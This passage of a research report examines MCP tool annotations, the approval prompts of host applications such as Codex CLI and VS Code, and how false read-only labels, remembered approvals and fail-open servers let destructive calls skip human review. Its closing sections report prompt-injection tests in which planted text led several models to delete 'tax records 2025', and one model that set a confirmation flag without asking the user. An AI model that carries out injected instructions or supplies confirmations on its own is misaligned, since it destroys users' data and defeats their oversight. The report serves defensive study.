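Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* covers some of the servers that the larger count left out. In August 2026 the registry listed 24,135 servers, of which 7,258 were active packages on npm, the main repository for JavaScript code, and ran on the user's computer. Afsar drew 400 of these at random and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. Of the 400, 195 started. Of the rest, 150 failed to complete the opening exchange of messages, 53 needed credentials, and two were unavailable.

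The 195 servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. One server had no tools. Of the other 194, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so developers seem to decide about labels for a whole server at once. An earlier, unreleased run found four partly labeled servers among 214, which suggests that partial labeling is rare but does happen. Because tools on the same server are labeled alike, the effective sample is 194 servers, 63% of which had no labels, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

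Afsar had previously run the same program on 24 hand-picked servers. On the 16 that started, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations. The list included many reference servers, which are examples for other developers and usually have annotations.

Popular servers don't necessarily label a larger share of their tools. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) ranked GitHub projects by stars, screened them by hand and kept 100 servers. Of the 1,856 tools they retrieved, only 325 (17.5%) had annotations. The paper focuses on security flaws, so it doesn't report which hints those 325 tools used or whether the values were plausible.

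### Why the counts differ

| Count | Servers | Tools | Tools with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | 4,838 remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without Pipeworx | 3,564 | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Afsar, random draw | 195 local npm servers | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Afsar, hand-picked | 16 | about 200 | 58.5% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues | 100 popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 17.5% |

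Remote servers may have more labels because the large app stores require them, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation. OpenAI's published schema for ChatGPT app submissions requires three of the four hints on every tool. Anthropic also requires hints in its directory of connectors, its name for MCP servers that work with Claude. A company that wants its hosted service in either store has to add labels, while a developer can publish a small npm package without them.

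Counting tools also gives large servers more weight. The two largest servers in Afsar's sample had 300 and 122 tools, together about 15% of the total, so the labeling decisions of two developers could have shifted the result by several percentage points. Pipeworx alone raised the registry figure by 21 points.

Some labels come from toolkits. StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, announced in July 2026 that it now annotates every tool it offers, using an internal field that records each action's effects. A change like this can label thousands of tools at once. The labels may be accurate if somebody filled in the internal field carefully, but a toolkit could write out default values that no one has considered. Trofimov and Novikov distinguished an explicit "false" from a missing hint, but they don't claim to know whether a tool's developer chose the value. Shi, Fu and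 colleagues excluded projects that generate their tool definitions at runtime, which may have removed some servers with automatic labels and lowered their figure.

None of these counts weights tools by how often people use them. Someone who connects only to a few well-known hosted services could see mostly labeled tools, even if few tools in the registry are labeled.

### What makes a label wrong

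A reply to tools/list contains only the server's own description of its tools. To judge whether that description is accurate, a researcher also needs the tools' code or a record of their behavior, and a rule for deciding when the description conflicts with that evidence.

The definitions in the MCP schema supply most of that rule. A label applies to every call the tool accepts, so a single exception is enough to make a reassuring label wrong:

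- readOnlyHint set to true is wrong if any permitted call modifies the environment.
- destructiveHint set to false is wrong if any permitted call does more than add something.
- destructiveHint set to true is wrong only if no permitted call can be destructive, because the schema says that such a tool "may" make destructive changes.

A missing hint is not a wrong one, since the author has made no claim.

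Even with this rule, some cases are hard to decide. Suppose a tool called read_note returns the text of a note and logs who opened it. Read literally, the rule makes readOnlyHint false, because the log is part of the tool's environment. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* list "write logs" among the actions that rule out a read-only label. But most web services log the requests they receive, so a strict reviewer would have to reject the label on nearly every remote tool, and it would no longer help hosts tell tools apart. HTTP avoids this problem by defining a safe method by what the client requests and expects. For approval prompts, a sensible test is whether the user or anyone else would notice the change. By this test, a tool that only adds to an operator's request log could still be labelled read-only, but an email tool that marks messages as read when it fetches them could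 not.

A delete_note tool might move the note to a recycle bin, where the user can restore it for 30 days. The tool isn't read-only, and it is destructive under the schema because it does more than add to the collection. It is also destructive under Anthropic's rule, which requires destructiveHint for tools that "modify or delete data". OpenAI's reviewers ask whether the tool can cause irreversible outcomes, so an author could defend setting destructiveHint to false while the note can be restored. That defense is weaker if the bin empties automatically after 30 days, since OpenAI also counts indirect side effects.

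The rules conflict in the opposite direction for email. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which trains models on tools with declared effects, classifies sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. OpenAI also counts messages that can't be unsent as destructive. The schema's literal wording makes send_email additive, so a developer who follows it could fail OpenAI's review.

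| Label | MCP schema | OpenAI's review | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_note writes a log, readOnlyHint true | wrong if read literally | wrong | no rule on logs |
| delete_note uses a recycle bin, destructiveHint false | wrong | defensible | wrong |
| send_email, destructiveHint false | right | wrong | unclear |

Any published error rate therefore depends on whose rules the researchers applied and who applied them. Yao and colleagues had two language models judge whether tools were destructive, and the models agreed with each other on 89% of them. Two people then checked 60 of the tools. They felt sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. If a study reports that a few percent of labels are wrong, borderline cases like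 these could account for the whole figure.

### Descriptions compared with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues did compare servers' statements with their code, using the checker for tool descriptions mentioned earlier. They checked 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. The checker followed each tool's calls to the project's own functions up to three levels deep and identified sensitive operations such as network requests or file deletions.

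Descriptions were missing from 2,170 tools. Of the 17,030 tools with descriptions, 1,907 (11.2%) had a mismatch. The 9.93% given earlier is a share of all tools, so it slightly understates the problem. About 35% of servers had at least one mismatch, but 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the cases.

The researchers sorted the mismatches into seven kinds. The last column of this table shows which hints each kind could make wrong under the schema's definitions.

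| Kind of mismatch | Example | Hint that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | The description promises a cloud search, but the code searches only local files | None |
| Undeclared function | A local file search also queries cloud storage | Depends on the extra function |
| Misclaimed function | A "search" tool deletes the file | readOnlyHint or destructiveHint |
| Ambiguous description | "Process local files" | None by itself |
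| Heavy use of resources | A search first builds an index of the whole disk | readOnlyHint, if the index is saved |
| Undeclared change | A search alters a folder's permissions | readOnlyHint |
| Data leak | A search uploads the user's query | openWorldHint |

Overclaiming was the most common kind of mismatch, at 35.4%. It is irrelevant to the hints because doing less than described doesn't make a tool more dangerous. Some individual cases are more worrying. One tool was described as running database queries "safely" but ran any query and saved the changes. Another was described to the model as requiring the user's approval for each order on a trading exchange, but its code submitted the order directly.

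The study covered descriptions (a tool's name, its plain-language text and the schema for its arguments) but not annotations. If an author writes "deletes a note" and sets readOnlyHint to true, the tool passes because its description matches the code, even though the hint is wrong. A tool whose description overclaims can still have accurate hints. The rate of wrong hints could therefore be higher or lower than 9.93%.

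### Audits of the hints themselves

The closest thing to a direct audit is a by-product of the work by Yao and colleagues. It is the 5.4% figure mentioned earlier, the share of pairings in which a destructive tool would run without approval even if every application prompted the user unless a label declared the tool safe. These tools have readOnlyHint set to true or destructiveHint set to false, and their servers don't ask the user for approval either. Because every application follows the same rule in this scenario, 5.4% is in effect the share of destructive tools that are wrongly labeled as safe and have no check by the server.

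That figure covers only tools that an automatic search flagged as possibly destructive. Adding the destructive tools that the search missed raises it to 10.6%, which Yao and colleagues call a lower bound because they assumed that tools their software never extracted had no annotations.

Some of these labels are probably correct under the schema. The researchers counted sending a message as destructive, so an email tool with destructiveHint set to false adds to their figure. They acknowledge that the models also classified some reversible actions as destructive. They don't separate false read-only labels, which are the more serious error, from disputed claims that a tool only adds things.

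Even so, both figures are well above the 1% error rate assumed in the earlier example about when to skip a prompt, but below that example's break-even rate of about one in six. The comparison is loose because the example covered only false read-only labels, and because mistakes with destructive tools are likely to do more harm than average.

Store reviewers have published little about the labels they see. OpenAI's plugin guidelines describe incorrect or missing labels as "a common cause of rejection" but don't give a number. Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, an FAQ page, attributes 30% of rejections to missing labels. This is a share of rejected submissions, not of all submissions, and it excludes labels that were present but wrong.

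In the forum post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim quotes a notice from OpenAI stating that one or more annotations did not appear to match a tool's behavior. The notice didn't name the tool, but the developer guessed that it was one that created a session on the company's server and had readOnlyHint set to true. Another post, *App rejected*, reports a first rejection for incorrect use of destructiveHint. These posts show that reviewers catch some mismatches and that at least one developer misunderstood what "read-only" means, but they don't show how often either happens.

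It is also unclear how thoroughly the stores check. OpenAI asks developers to justify each hint and may use automated scans or manual review. It also periodically compares a published tool's definition with the server's current one, but changes to the server's code take effect before any scan can find them. Anthropic scans every submission automatically, but its reviewers functionally test each tool only for listings it marks as Verified.

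No published study appears to have taken a random sample of labeled tools, read their code and reported how often each hint is wrong. Trofimov and Novikov note that checking whether tools behave better than their annotations suggest would require analyzing their implementations. Such an audit would have to be fairly large to be useful to hosts, because even if researchers checked 300 randomly chosen tools marked read-only and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

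## How host applications decide when to ask

VS Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, skip some approval prompts based on a tool's hints. Other hosts ask for approval regardless of the hints, and many applications never ask.

### How many applications have an approval step

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers. The researchers ran 46 searches on GitHub, which returned 21,355 repositories, and kept the 6,994 with at least 10 stars and 10 KB of content. They then used GPT-5 to sort these into applications, servers, programming libraries, documentation and unrelated projects. They had sorted 68 of the repositories by hand, and GPT-5's classifications matched theirs on 65.

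They then read the code of 50 applications to draw up categories, which a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, applied to the full set. To assess human oversight, they gave the model files from each application, chosen by keyword, and instructed it to count an approval step only if the code clearly showed that a tool call waits until the user allows or denies it.

Of the 1,714 applications with a clear answer, 638 (37.2%) had an approval step. ChatMCP, for example, opens a dialog that the user has to answer. In the other 62.8%, a request from the model was enough to run any enabled tool. NextChat, for example, passes the request straight to the server and only logs it. More applications (77.2%) let users switch servers or tools on or off in advance, but 20.0% had neither this control nor an approval step.

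The 37.2% is only a rough guide to how often people see a prompt. About a fifth of the applications are tools for testing or building AI systems, and another tenth are infrastructure such as proxies, where there may be no user to ask. The criterion for an approval step doesn't mention default settings, so an application may count even if the step is off by default. On the other hand, GPT-5 mini could have missed approval code outside the files it received. When the researchers checked 30 more applications by hand, 96.5% of the model's answers across all categories were correct.

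### The defaults of eight hosts

The study covers only open-source software, which leaves out ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor. Yao and colleagues included closed-source applications in their comparison of hosts, but assessed them from documentation instead of source code. Their totals imply that in the seven they added, including Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Cursor, more than 99% of destructive calls would trigger a prompt, a refusal or a check by a classifier.

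OpenAI's developer guidelines for ChatGPT, *Plugins*, require clear labels on destructive actions so that hosts can ask for confirmation before running them. The table lists each host's default for an ordinary MCP tool call. A dash marks a point the table doesn't specify.

| Host | Default | Effect of hints | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Asks about some calls | Help determine which calls | OpenAI, August 2026 |
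| Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor | Ask about or screen nearly all destructive calls | — | Yao and colleagues, November 2026 |
| VS Code | Asks, except for sandboxed servers | Read-only tools run without a prompt | Yao and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Codex CLI | Depends on the hints | Three of the four hints count | Yao and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | A destructive hint changes nothing | Yao and colleagues, November 2026 |
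| Goose | Runs the call | A destructive hint changes nothing | Yao and colleagues, November 2026 |

VS Code can run a destructive tool without asking the user for approval if the tool is falsely marked as read-only. Goose doesn't ask for approval by default.

According to Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, Claude Code also has an auto mode in which a second model assesses the risk of a call instead of relying only on the hints. In ChatGPT, a plugin can display its own small interface in the chat. OpenAI's *Reference* explains that if a call needs approval, ChatGPT loads the call's arguments into that interface only after the user approves.

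Users may not know that a hint contributed to an approval prompt. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reported that no MCP client showed hints in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by hint.

### Codex CLI's rule, tool by tool

Codex CLI makes the most detailed use of hints among these hosts, and its rule has changed several times. Until February 20, 2026, it asked only if readOnlyHint was explicitly false and either destructiveHint or openWorldHint was explicitly true. That day's change, colby-oai (2026), in *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*, replaced this with two tests:

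1. If destructiveHint is explicitly true, ask.
2. Otherwise, ask only if readOnlyHint is explicitly false and openWorldHint is explicitly true.

In their November paper, Yao and colleagues found that Codex CLI had a stricter default. It now asks for approval unless the server has labeled the tool as not destructive and either read-only or closed-world.

Users can also choose the "writes" mode, which OpenAI added on July 7, 2026. As Vaughan explains in *The Writes Mode* (2026), it runs tools marked read-only without asking and asks before running any others, including those marked destructive.

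The next table applies all four rules to the notes server and a few other tools. It lists the hints in the order read-only, destructive, open-world.

| Tool | Hints | Before Feb. 20 | After Feb. 20 | November default | "Writes" mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| list_notes | true, false, false | run | run | run | run |
| add_note | false, false, false | run | run | run | ask |
| send_email | false, false, true | ask | ask | ask | ask |
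| delete_note | false, true, false | ask | ask | ask | ask |
| Contradictory tool | true, true, false | run | ask | ask | ask |
| Unlabeled tool | none | run | run | ask | ask |

All four rules give the expected result for list_notes and delete_note if their labels are correct. They also prompt for send_email because it reaches the outside world. By default, add_note runs without a prompt because it only adds to a closed collection. A user who wants to approve every new note needs the "writes" mode.

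The February change dealt with tools marked both read-only and destructive. Under the MCP schema, destructiveHint has no meaning when readOnlyHint is true, so the older rule was a defensible reading. Codex CLI now gives destructiveHint precedence, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states this as a general policy for destructive tools. The change has little effect on honest tool authors, since few of them would set both hints to true on purpose.

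Under the February rule, an unlabeled tool ran without a prompt, because a missing hint was neither explicitly true nor explicitly false and so met neither test. If an author had left delete_note unlabeled, expecting hosts to treat missing hints as the riskiest case, it would have run without a prompt. The same would have happened if the author had set only readOnlyHint to false.

Vaughan still wrote in July that unlabeled tools run without a prompt in the ordinary automatic mode. This matches the February code but not what Yao and colleagues found later. The library *smg-mcp 2.2.0* avoids the problem by replacing missing hints with cautious values before making approval decisions.

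The February function takes only the tool's annotations as input. It doesn't check the server's identity, so it treats a read-only label from a stranger the same as one from the user's own company.

### Remembered approvals and administrators' settings

When Codex users approve a call, they can have Codex remember the approval for the rest of the session. According to Vaughan, Codex stores the approval under the server, the connector (the service the tool belongs to) and the tool's name, but not the arguments. If a user approves delete_note for "old draft" and has Codex remember the approval, a later call to delete "tax records 2025" in the same session will run without a prompt. The planted instruction in the test by Yao and colleagues requested this same deletion.

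OpenAI has since reworded the choices. Matin's *add(core): arc_monitor* changed "Approve Once" to "Allow" and "Allow for this session", which makes the duration clearer but still doesn't mention the arguments. The "writes" mode avoids the problem by not offering to remember approvals, so every call that may change something triggers a new prompt.

Codex can also block tools outright. If destructive_enabled is set to false for an app, Codex refuses to run any of that app's tools that are labeled destructive, and a similar setting covers open-world tools. These blocks are firmer than a prompt because nobody can click through them, but they depend on the same labels. Vaughan points out that a tool that can write will still run when destructive tools are blocked if its author marked it read-only.

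Organizations can enforce some Codex settings centrally. One of these settings sends approval requests to a reviewer agent, a second model that checks for data theft, destructive actions and similar risks. Administrators can restrict this option or replace part of the reviewer's policy, and their version overrides the user's. They can also have Codex export a record of each approval decision, including whether it came from the user or a configuration setting.

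The reviewer agent evaluates only actions that already need approval. According to OpenAI, these include tool calls that need approval because of their annotations or the configured approval mode. If a false read-only hint exempts a call from approval, neither the user nor the reviewer agent examines it.

Administrators also have to keep up with changes to the product. In June 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed an "untrusted" approval policy, under which Codex asked before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI removed the policy on August 20. Sessions configured to use it now stop with an error, which is inconvenient but better than continuing with fewer prompts and no warning.

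### When a directory reviews the labels

OpenAI reviews plugins for its ChatGPT and Codex directory, which gives hosts some reason to trust the labels of listed tools. Only verified people or organizations can submit a plugin. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, the submission portal scans the developer's MCP server and validates the information about its tools. In *MCP submission blocked*, one developer complained that the form kept rejecting tools that already had all three required hints.

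The dashboard displays the label values that the server sends, and OpenAI warns that a developer's written justifications don't override them. If the server declares that a tool is not read-only, calling it "functionally read-only" in the justification doesn't change the label. To correct it, the developer has to update the server, deploy the change and scan the tools again. This ensures that reviewers check the same label that hosts will later receive.

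The guidelines are also stricter than the MCP schema about what counts as read-only. A read-only tool must have no side effects and be safe to retry. If an action sends data outside the current boundary, such as uploading a file, developers must present it as a write action so that the host can ask first or show a preview. This partly addresses the risk that a tool reveals private data without changing anything.

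Developers still disagree about how to apply these rules. In the forum thread *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a reply advised marking a tool that generates checkout links as read-only, reasoning that it creates no data. But such a tool may create a session at the payment provider, and Hyunje_kim suspected that this kind of side effect had caused a rejection.

A wrong label can lead to more than a delay for the developer. OpenAI may remove an approved plugin that it later finds in violation, and misrepresentation or hidden behavior can lead to removal from the program. Identity verification makes it harder for developers to escape these penalties by registering under a new name. The MCP specification itself has no such penalties.

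When tools are reviewed, developers still write the labels, but a second party checks them. A malicious developer therefore has to get past the reviewers and risks losing access to a large audience. This lowers q, the chance in the earlier calculation that a call to a tool labeled read-only does harm, by an unknown amount.

The first review can also become outdated as the server changes. According to OpenAI, the directory automatically picks up changes to a published server, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. So a new or altered label may reach users without human review.

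The review covers only tools in the directory. If a user adds an unlisted server to Codex CLI, nobody at OpenAI has checked its labels. A host could reasonably skip prompts only for tools whose labels were reviewed for a directory, and ask about all others.

### Other uses of the hints

Codex CLI also uses readOnlyHint to save time by running tools that change nothing in parallel. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI*, gives the example of three lookups that take 500 milliseconds each and one write that takes 200. Running all four in sequence takes 1,700 milliseconds, but running the lookups together cuts the total to about 700. A false label could cause trouble even without an attacker, since a tool marked read-only might change a record while another tool is reading it.

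GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode for users who want an agent to look at their projects but not change them. Model Context Protocol calls it the closest thing in production to filtering tools by their hints, and reports that about 17% of users had enabled it. A mode like this can give better protection than an approval prompt because the agent has no access to write tools, and nobody has to make a decision during the task. But the user has to know beforehand that the task needs no changes.

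Some organizations put a gateway, a program that checks and forwards tool calls, between their agents and the servers. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes one that sorts tools into three types:

- A tool marked destructive needs permission for destructive calls.
- A tool marked read-only needs permission for read calls.
- Any other tool, including an unlabeled one, needs permission for write calls.

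Each agent has an access token that grants some of these permissions. An agent that prepares reports could have a token for read calls only, so the gateway would refuse delete_note even if the user clicked "allow" in the host.

The specification assumes that an unlabeled tool is destructive. MCPProxy presents its sorting as following the specification's cautious defaults, but it groups unlabeled tools with write tools. An agent allowed to make write calls but not destructive ones can therefore use an unlabeled deletion tool through the gateway.

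A gateway or policy engine can also combine hints with what has already happened in a session. One of Model Context Protocol's examples is a rule that blocks open-world tools once the session has accessed private data. Similarly, Matin's change to Codex sends the approval request and relevant parts of the conversation to a separate risk monitor, which can have Codex ask the user or block the call.

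An AI extension for the content management system TYPO3 stores readOnlyHint for display but never uses it to decide whether a tool needs approval, because "a remote server must not be able to influence its own authorisation". Instead, the website's operator sets this requirement for each server.

The extension's developers also rejected treating every imported tool as a risky write for this purpose, because that would interrupt every call and make the feature unusable. Their solution keeps the decision away from the server, but it applies to every tool on a server, so if the notes server needs approval, the user has to approve list_notes as well as delete_note.

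### Sandboxes or more labels

Model Context Protocol (MCP) partly attributes the uneven use of hints to a split between two groups of users. Developers who build autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. Companies that adopt MCP want more kinds of labels than the protocol currently has.

The developers have a strong case for fewer prompts when an agent works on local files. By default, Codex confines its commands to the current project and turns off their network access, so the agent can edit and test code for hours without asking. OpenAI also recommends version control, which lets the user undo unwanted edits. Prompts do more harm than good in an automated overnight run because nobody is there to answer them, so Vaughan advises against using the "writes" mode then.

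The case for relying on a sandbox is weaker for remote services, because a sandbox on the user's machine can't restrict what they do. The remaining protections are an approval prompt, an access token with limited permissions, or a rule that blocks the tool.

This problem is probably growing. Majeed and colleagues cite Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, which found that tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. The trend also makes prompts more tiresome, because a host that asks before every write must now ask much more often.

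Companies want labels because they can't write a separate rule for every tool. If the labels are reliable, an administrator can use one setting to block destructive tools across a dozen servers, including any tools added later. More labels would do little to help someone who has connected an unfamiliar server, because its author may have labeled the tools falsely.

Hosts can combine sandboxing with tool annotations. VS Code, for example, skips its prompt both for servers in a sandbox and for tools marked read-only. For an unfamiliar local server, the sandbox is the better reason to skip the prompt because its protection doesn't depend on the label being accurate.

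## Measurements of servers and hosts together

Measurements of only hosts or only servers can't show how often a destructive call goes to a person for approval, because prompts on one side can make up for missing prompts on the other. In work published in November 2026, Yao and colleagues combined measurements of both sides, taken mostly from source code, to find out whether anything makes a destructive call wait for a human decision under default settings.

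### What servers do before a destructive call

The official registry listed 29,242 GitHub repositories. The researchers narrowed these to 17,554 public projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, then took the 200 with the most stars and a random 800 of the rest. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in this sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on their names, labels, descriptions and confirmation code. The researchers used language models to check the code of 366 of the flagged tools. The models classified 269 as destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

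The models also sorted the tools into five tiers by the strongest check the server makes by default:

| Tier | Before the tool runs | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No check and no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | No check, but a destructive label | 20% |
| T2 | The server wants a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | The server asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
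| T4 | The server refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools thus have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. The split between labeled and unlabeled tools is much less certain, and the 70% could be from 43% to 88%. The rule-based program missed most destructive tools, so the researchers had to estimate the rest from 40 repositories whose tools they listed in full. The missed tools came from 17 of those repositories, and leaving out any one of the 17 keeps the 90% estimate between 87% and 91%.

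The tiers seem reliable. Two people labeled 60 tools without seeing the models' answers, and their tiers matched the models' for 58. The researchers also changed the confirmation code or labels of 20 tools in copies of real repositories, and the models put all 20 in the right tier. Deciding which tools are destructive was harder, since the models counted some reversible actions as destructive. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools and shift the tiers by a few percentage points.

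Popular projects are no safer by this measure. In the 200 most-starred repositories, 43% of the flagged destructive tools had neither a label nor a check, compared with 34% in the other repositories.

### When the host can't relay the question

Yao and colleagues read all 36 repositories that mention elicitation, because it is too rare for a random sample of tools to give much information about it. In 19 of them, they found 168 tools that by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse (fail closed), 30 go ahead (fail open), and the other 100 fall back to a confirmation argument that the model can fill in. In that case, 130 of the 168 tools (77%) can therefore run without a person's approval.

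MongoDB's *Security, Governance, and Auditability* warns that the company's server runs tools without confirmation if the client does not support elicitation. This behavior is deliberate, since the server's code, mirrored on Glama, includes a test that the drop-database tool skips confirmation in such clients.

The server for the Couchbase database also fails open, and it requests no confirmation until an operator lists the tools that need it. Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* (2026) explains that the setting applies to tools, not actions. If an operator lists only delete_document_by_id, the user isn't asked to confirm when the model deletes the same document with a query through run_sql_plus_plus_query.

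Harness, which makes software for building and deploying programs, takes a middle course when the client lacks elicitation. According to *Approvals and safety*, its server still creates, updates and executes things, but refuses to delete them. That keeps most of the server usable in hosts such as Claude Desktop, which Harness lists as not yet supporting elicitation. However, it also lets the server run a deployment without confirmation, and the wrong deployment can do a lot of damage. An operator can turn off all confirmations, including those for deletions, for agents that work unattended.

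Yao and colleagues favor refusing, in line with an old computer security principle that a system should deny access unless it has a reason to grant it.

### Hosts that never ask

The host sample consists of 41 open-source projects, mostly the most-starred in their categories. Of these, 25 are applications and 16 are toolkits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host's code does with an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation. A second agent from a different company retraced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

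Thirty-two hosts (16 applications and all 16 toolkits) had no approval step by default. Seven other applications prompt before ordinary calls, Codex CLI uses the labels to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code has a language model classify the call. A few of the 32 have narrower checks. LobeHub, for example, asks for approval before running blacklisted shell commands or accessing files that hold credentials, but it would run delete_note without asking.

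A destructive label changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts, the exceptions being Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Some of the 39 prompt the user with or without the label, and the rest ignore it. A label is the only safeguard for a fifth of destructive tools, and it has almost no effect in practice.

It's debatable whether the toolkits belong in this count, because a toolkit often has no user interface and its makers expect developers to add approval themselves. Seven of the 16 toolkits offer a dedicated approval option and five offer a general hook that runs before each call, but a developer who follows the minimal example gets neither. The applications are the fairer test, and eight of the 25 (32%) have a rule-based approval step by default. This is close to the 37.2% that Majeed and colleagues found in a much larger set with a different method.

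### One tool in four hosts

To combine the two sides, Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host, which gives 6,725 pairs for the applications alone. Take MongoDB's drop-database tool and Cline, a coding assistant:

1. The model requests drop-database. Cline doesn't prompt before MCP calls, so the request goes to the server.
2. The server would ask the user, but Cline hasn't declared that it supports elicitation.
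3. The server fails open and drops the database. The pair counts as unapproved.

The same tool gives different results in other hosts:

| Host | Prompts by default | Relays the server's question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | no | no | Nobody asks |
| Goose | no | yes | The server asks |
| Gemini CLI | yes | no | The host asks |
| VS Code | yes | yes | Both ask |

If the server failed closed instead, it would refuse in Cline and also in Gemini CLI, where the user had just approved the call.

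Of all pairs involving the 25 applications, 60.7% have no enforced approval. The host prompts the user in 31.9%, the server asks the user in 2.9% and refuses in 0.4%, and Qwen Code's classifier accounts for most of the remainder. The 60.7% is close to the share of applications without an approval step (64%) because servers so rarely ask or refuse when the host has no such step. The figure therefore depends heavily on which hosts the researchers chose. Including the toolkits raises it to 74.9%, and adding seven closed-source applications to the original 25 lowers it to 47.5%.

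These figures are shares of combinations, not of users or calls, so an application with a thousand users counts as much as one with a million. Many people also work in closed-source products such as Claude Code and Cursor, where the defaults are stricter. On the other hand, the figures are calculated as if users leave the prompts on, but many hosts let them choose "always allow".

### What changing the defaults would do

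Yao and colleagues then recalculated the shares under three changes, each applied everywhere at once. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that the program flagged but the models judged not destructive.

| Default | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User asked about a harmless flagged tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
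| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool has a safe label | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Supporting elicitation in every host would achieve little because so few tools send a question. If every tool failed closed, most destructive tools would stop working in the 18 of 25 applications that don't relay questions by default. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the user would approve the call in the host and the server would still refuse it.

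Prompting for every tool without a read-only or non-destructive label works best, but users would face far more prompts. The 82.6% leaves out some of these prompts because it covers only tools the program classified as destructive, and an unlabeled list_notes would trigger a prompt too. Server authors could reduce the prompts by labeling their harmless tools, but a host that skips prompts for tools labeled safe also gives authors a reason to label tools falsely, as Internet Explorer did with P3P.

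Some of those false labels would come from reputable companies. MongoDB labels its aggregate tool read-only because the tool belongs to the "read" category. But MongoDB warns that a query sent through the tool can include a step that overwrites an entire collection. A host that trusted the label would not prompt the user for approval. MongoDB's server requests confirmation for such queries, but only if the host can relay the request to the user. An account with read-only permissions blocks the write in any case.

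Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts could skip the prompt only for tools marked read-only. This would catch tools wrongly marked non-destructive, but it would add still more prompts. It wouldn't help with `aggregate`.

### Live tests with a notes server

The researchers also ran the notes server described at the start of this report, using a list in memory so nobody lost real data. They built three versions of delete_note. One had only a destructive label, one used elicitation to request confirmation and deleted nothing if elicitation was unavailable, and one required confirm=true.

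The first request was an ordinary deletion of the note "old draft". In the version with only a label, the coding agent opencode and four toolkits deleted the note without prompting the user. In the flag version, the model supplied the flag. In the elicitation version, one of the toolkits, fast-agent, displayed the form, but the other four hosts hadn't declared support for elicitation, so the server refused. Codex CLI and another coding agent, Crush, showed an approval dialog before the call reached the server, and canceling it prevented the deletion. When Codex CLI ran without a user, it refused the call in all three versions.

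For the attack, the researchers wrote the planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" in four styles and ran each style five times on each of the four toolkits. They did this in three setups: the label-only server, the flag server with planted text that mentioned the flag, and the flag server with planted text that did not. That made 240 runs for each of five low-cost models. The table shows how often each model carried out the planted deletion.

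| Model | Label only (of 80) | Flag, not mentioned (of 80) | Flag, mentioned (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 58 | 77 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 51 | 53 | 153 |
| Mistral Small | 43 | 17 | 41 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of 960 runs combined, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did. The choice of toolkit made little difference, as each toolkit had 105 to 126 deletions in its 240 runs with those four models. The 50% rate is weak evidence about stronger models, which resist injection much better, and GPT-4o-mini, the worst performer, dates from 2024. The results for attempted deletions generalize better. On the label-only server, all 180 attempts succeeded because nothing was in place to block them.

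The flag helped a little. When the planted text didn't mention it, the four models deleted the tax records in 40% of runs, down from 56% with only a label. The models found the flag easily because it appeared in both the tool's argument list and the server's refusal, and 127 of 169 attempts succeeded. When the planted text mentioned the flag, the deletion rate rose to 54%.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted every attack, but its behavior is further evidence against relying on the flag. When deleting "old draft" at the user's request, it set confirm=true on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server requested confirmation and without checking with the user.

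### Confirmation flags in database software

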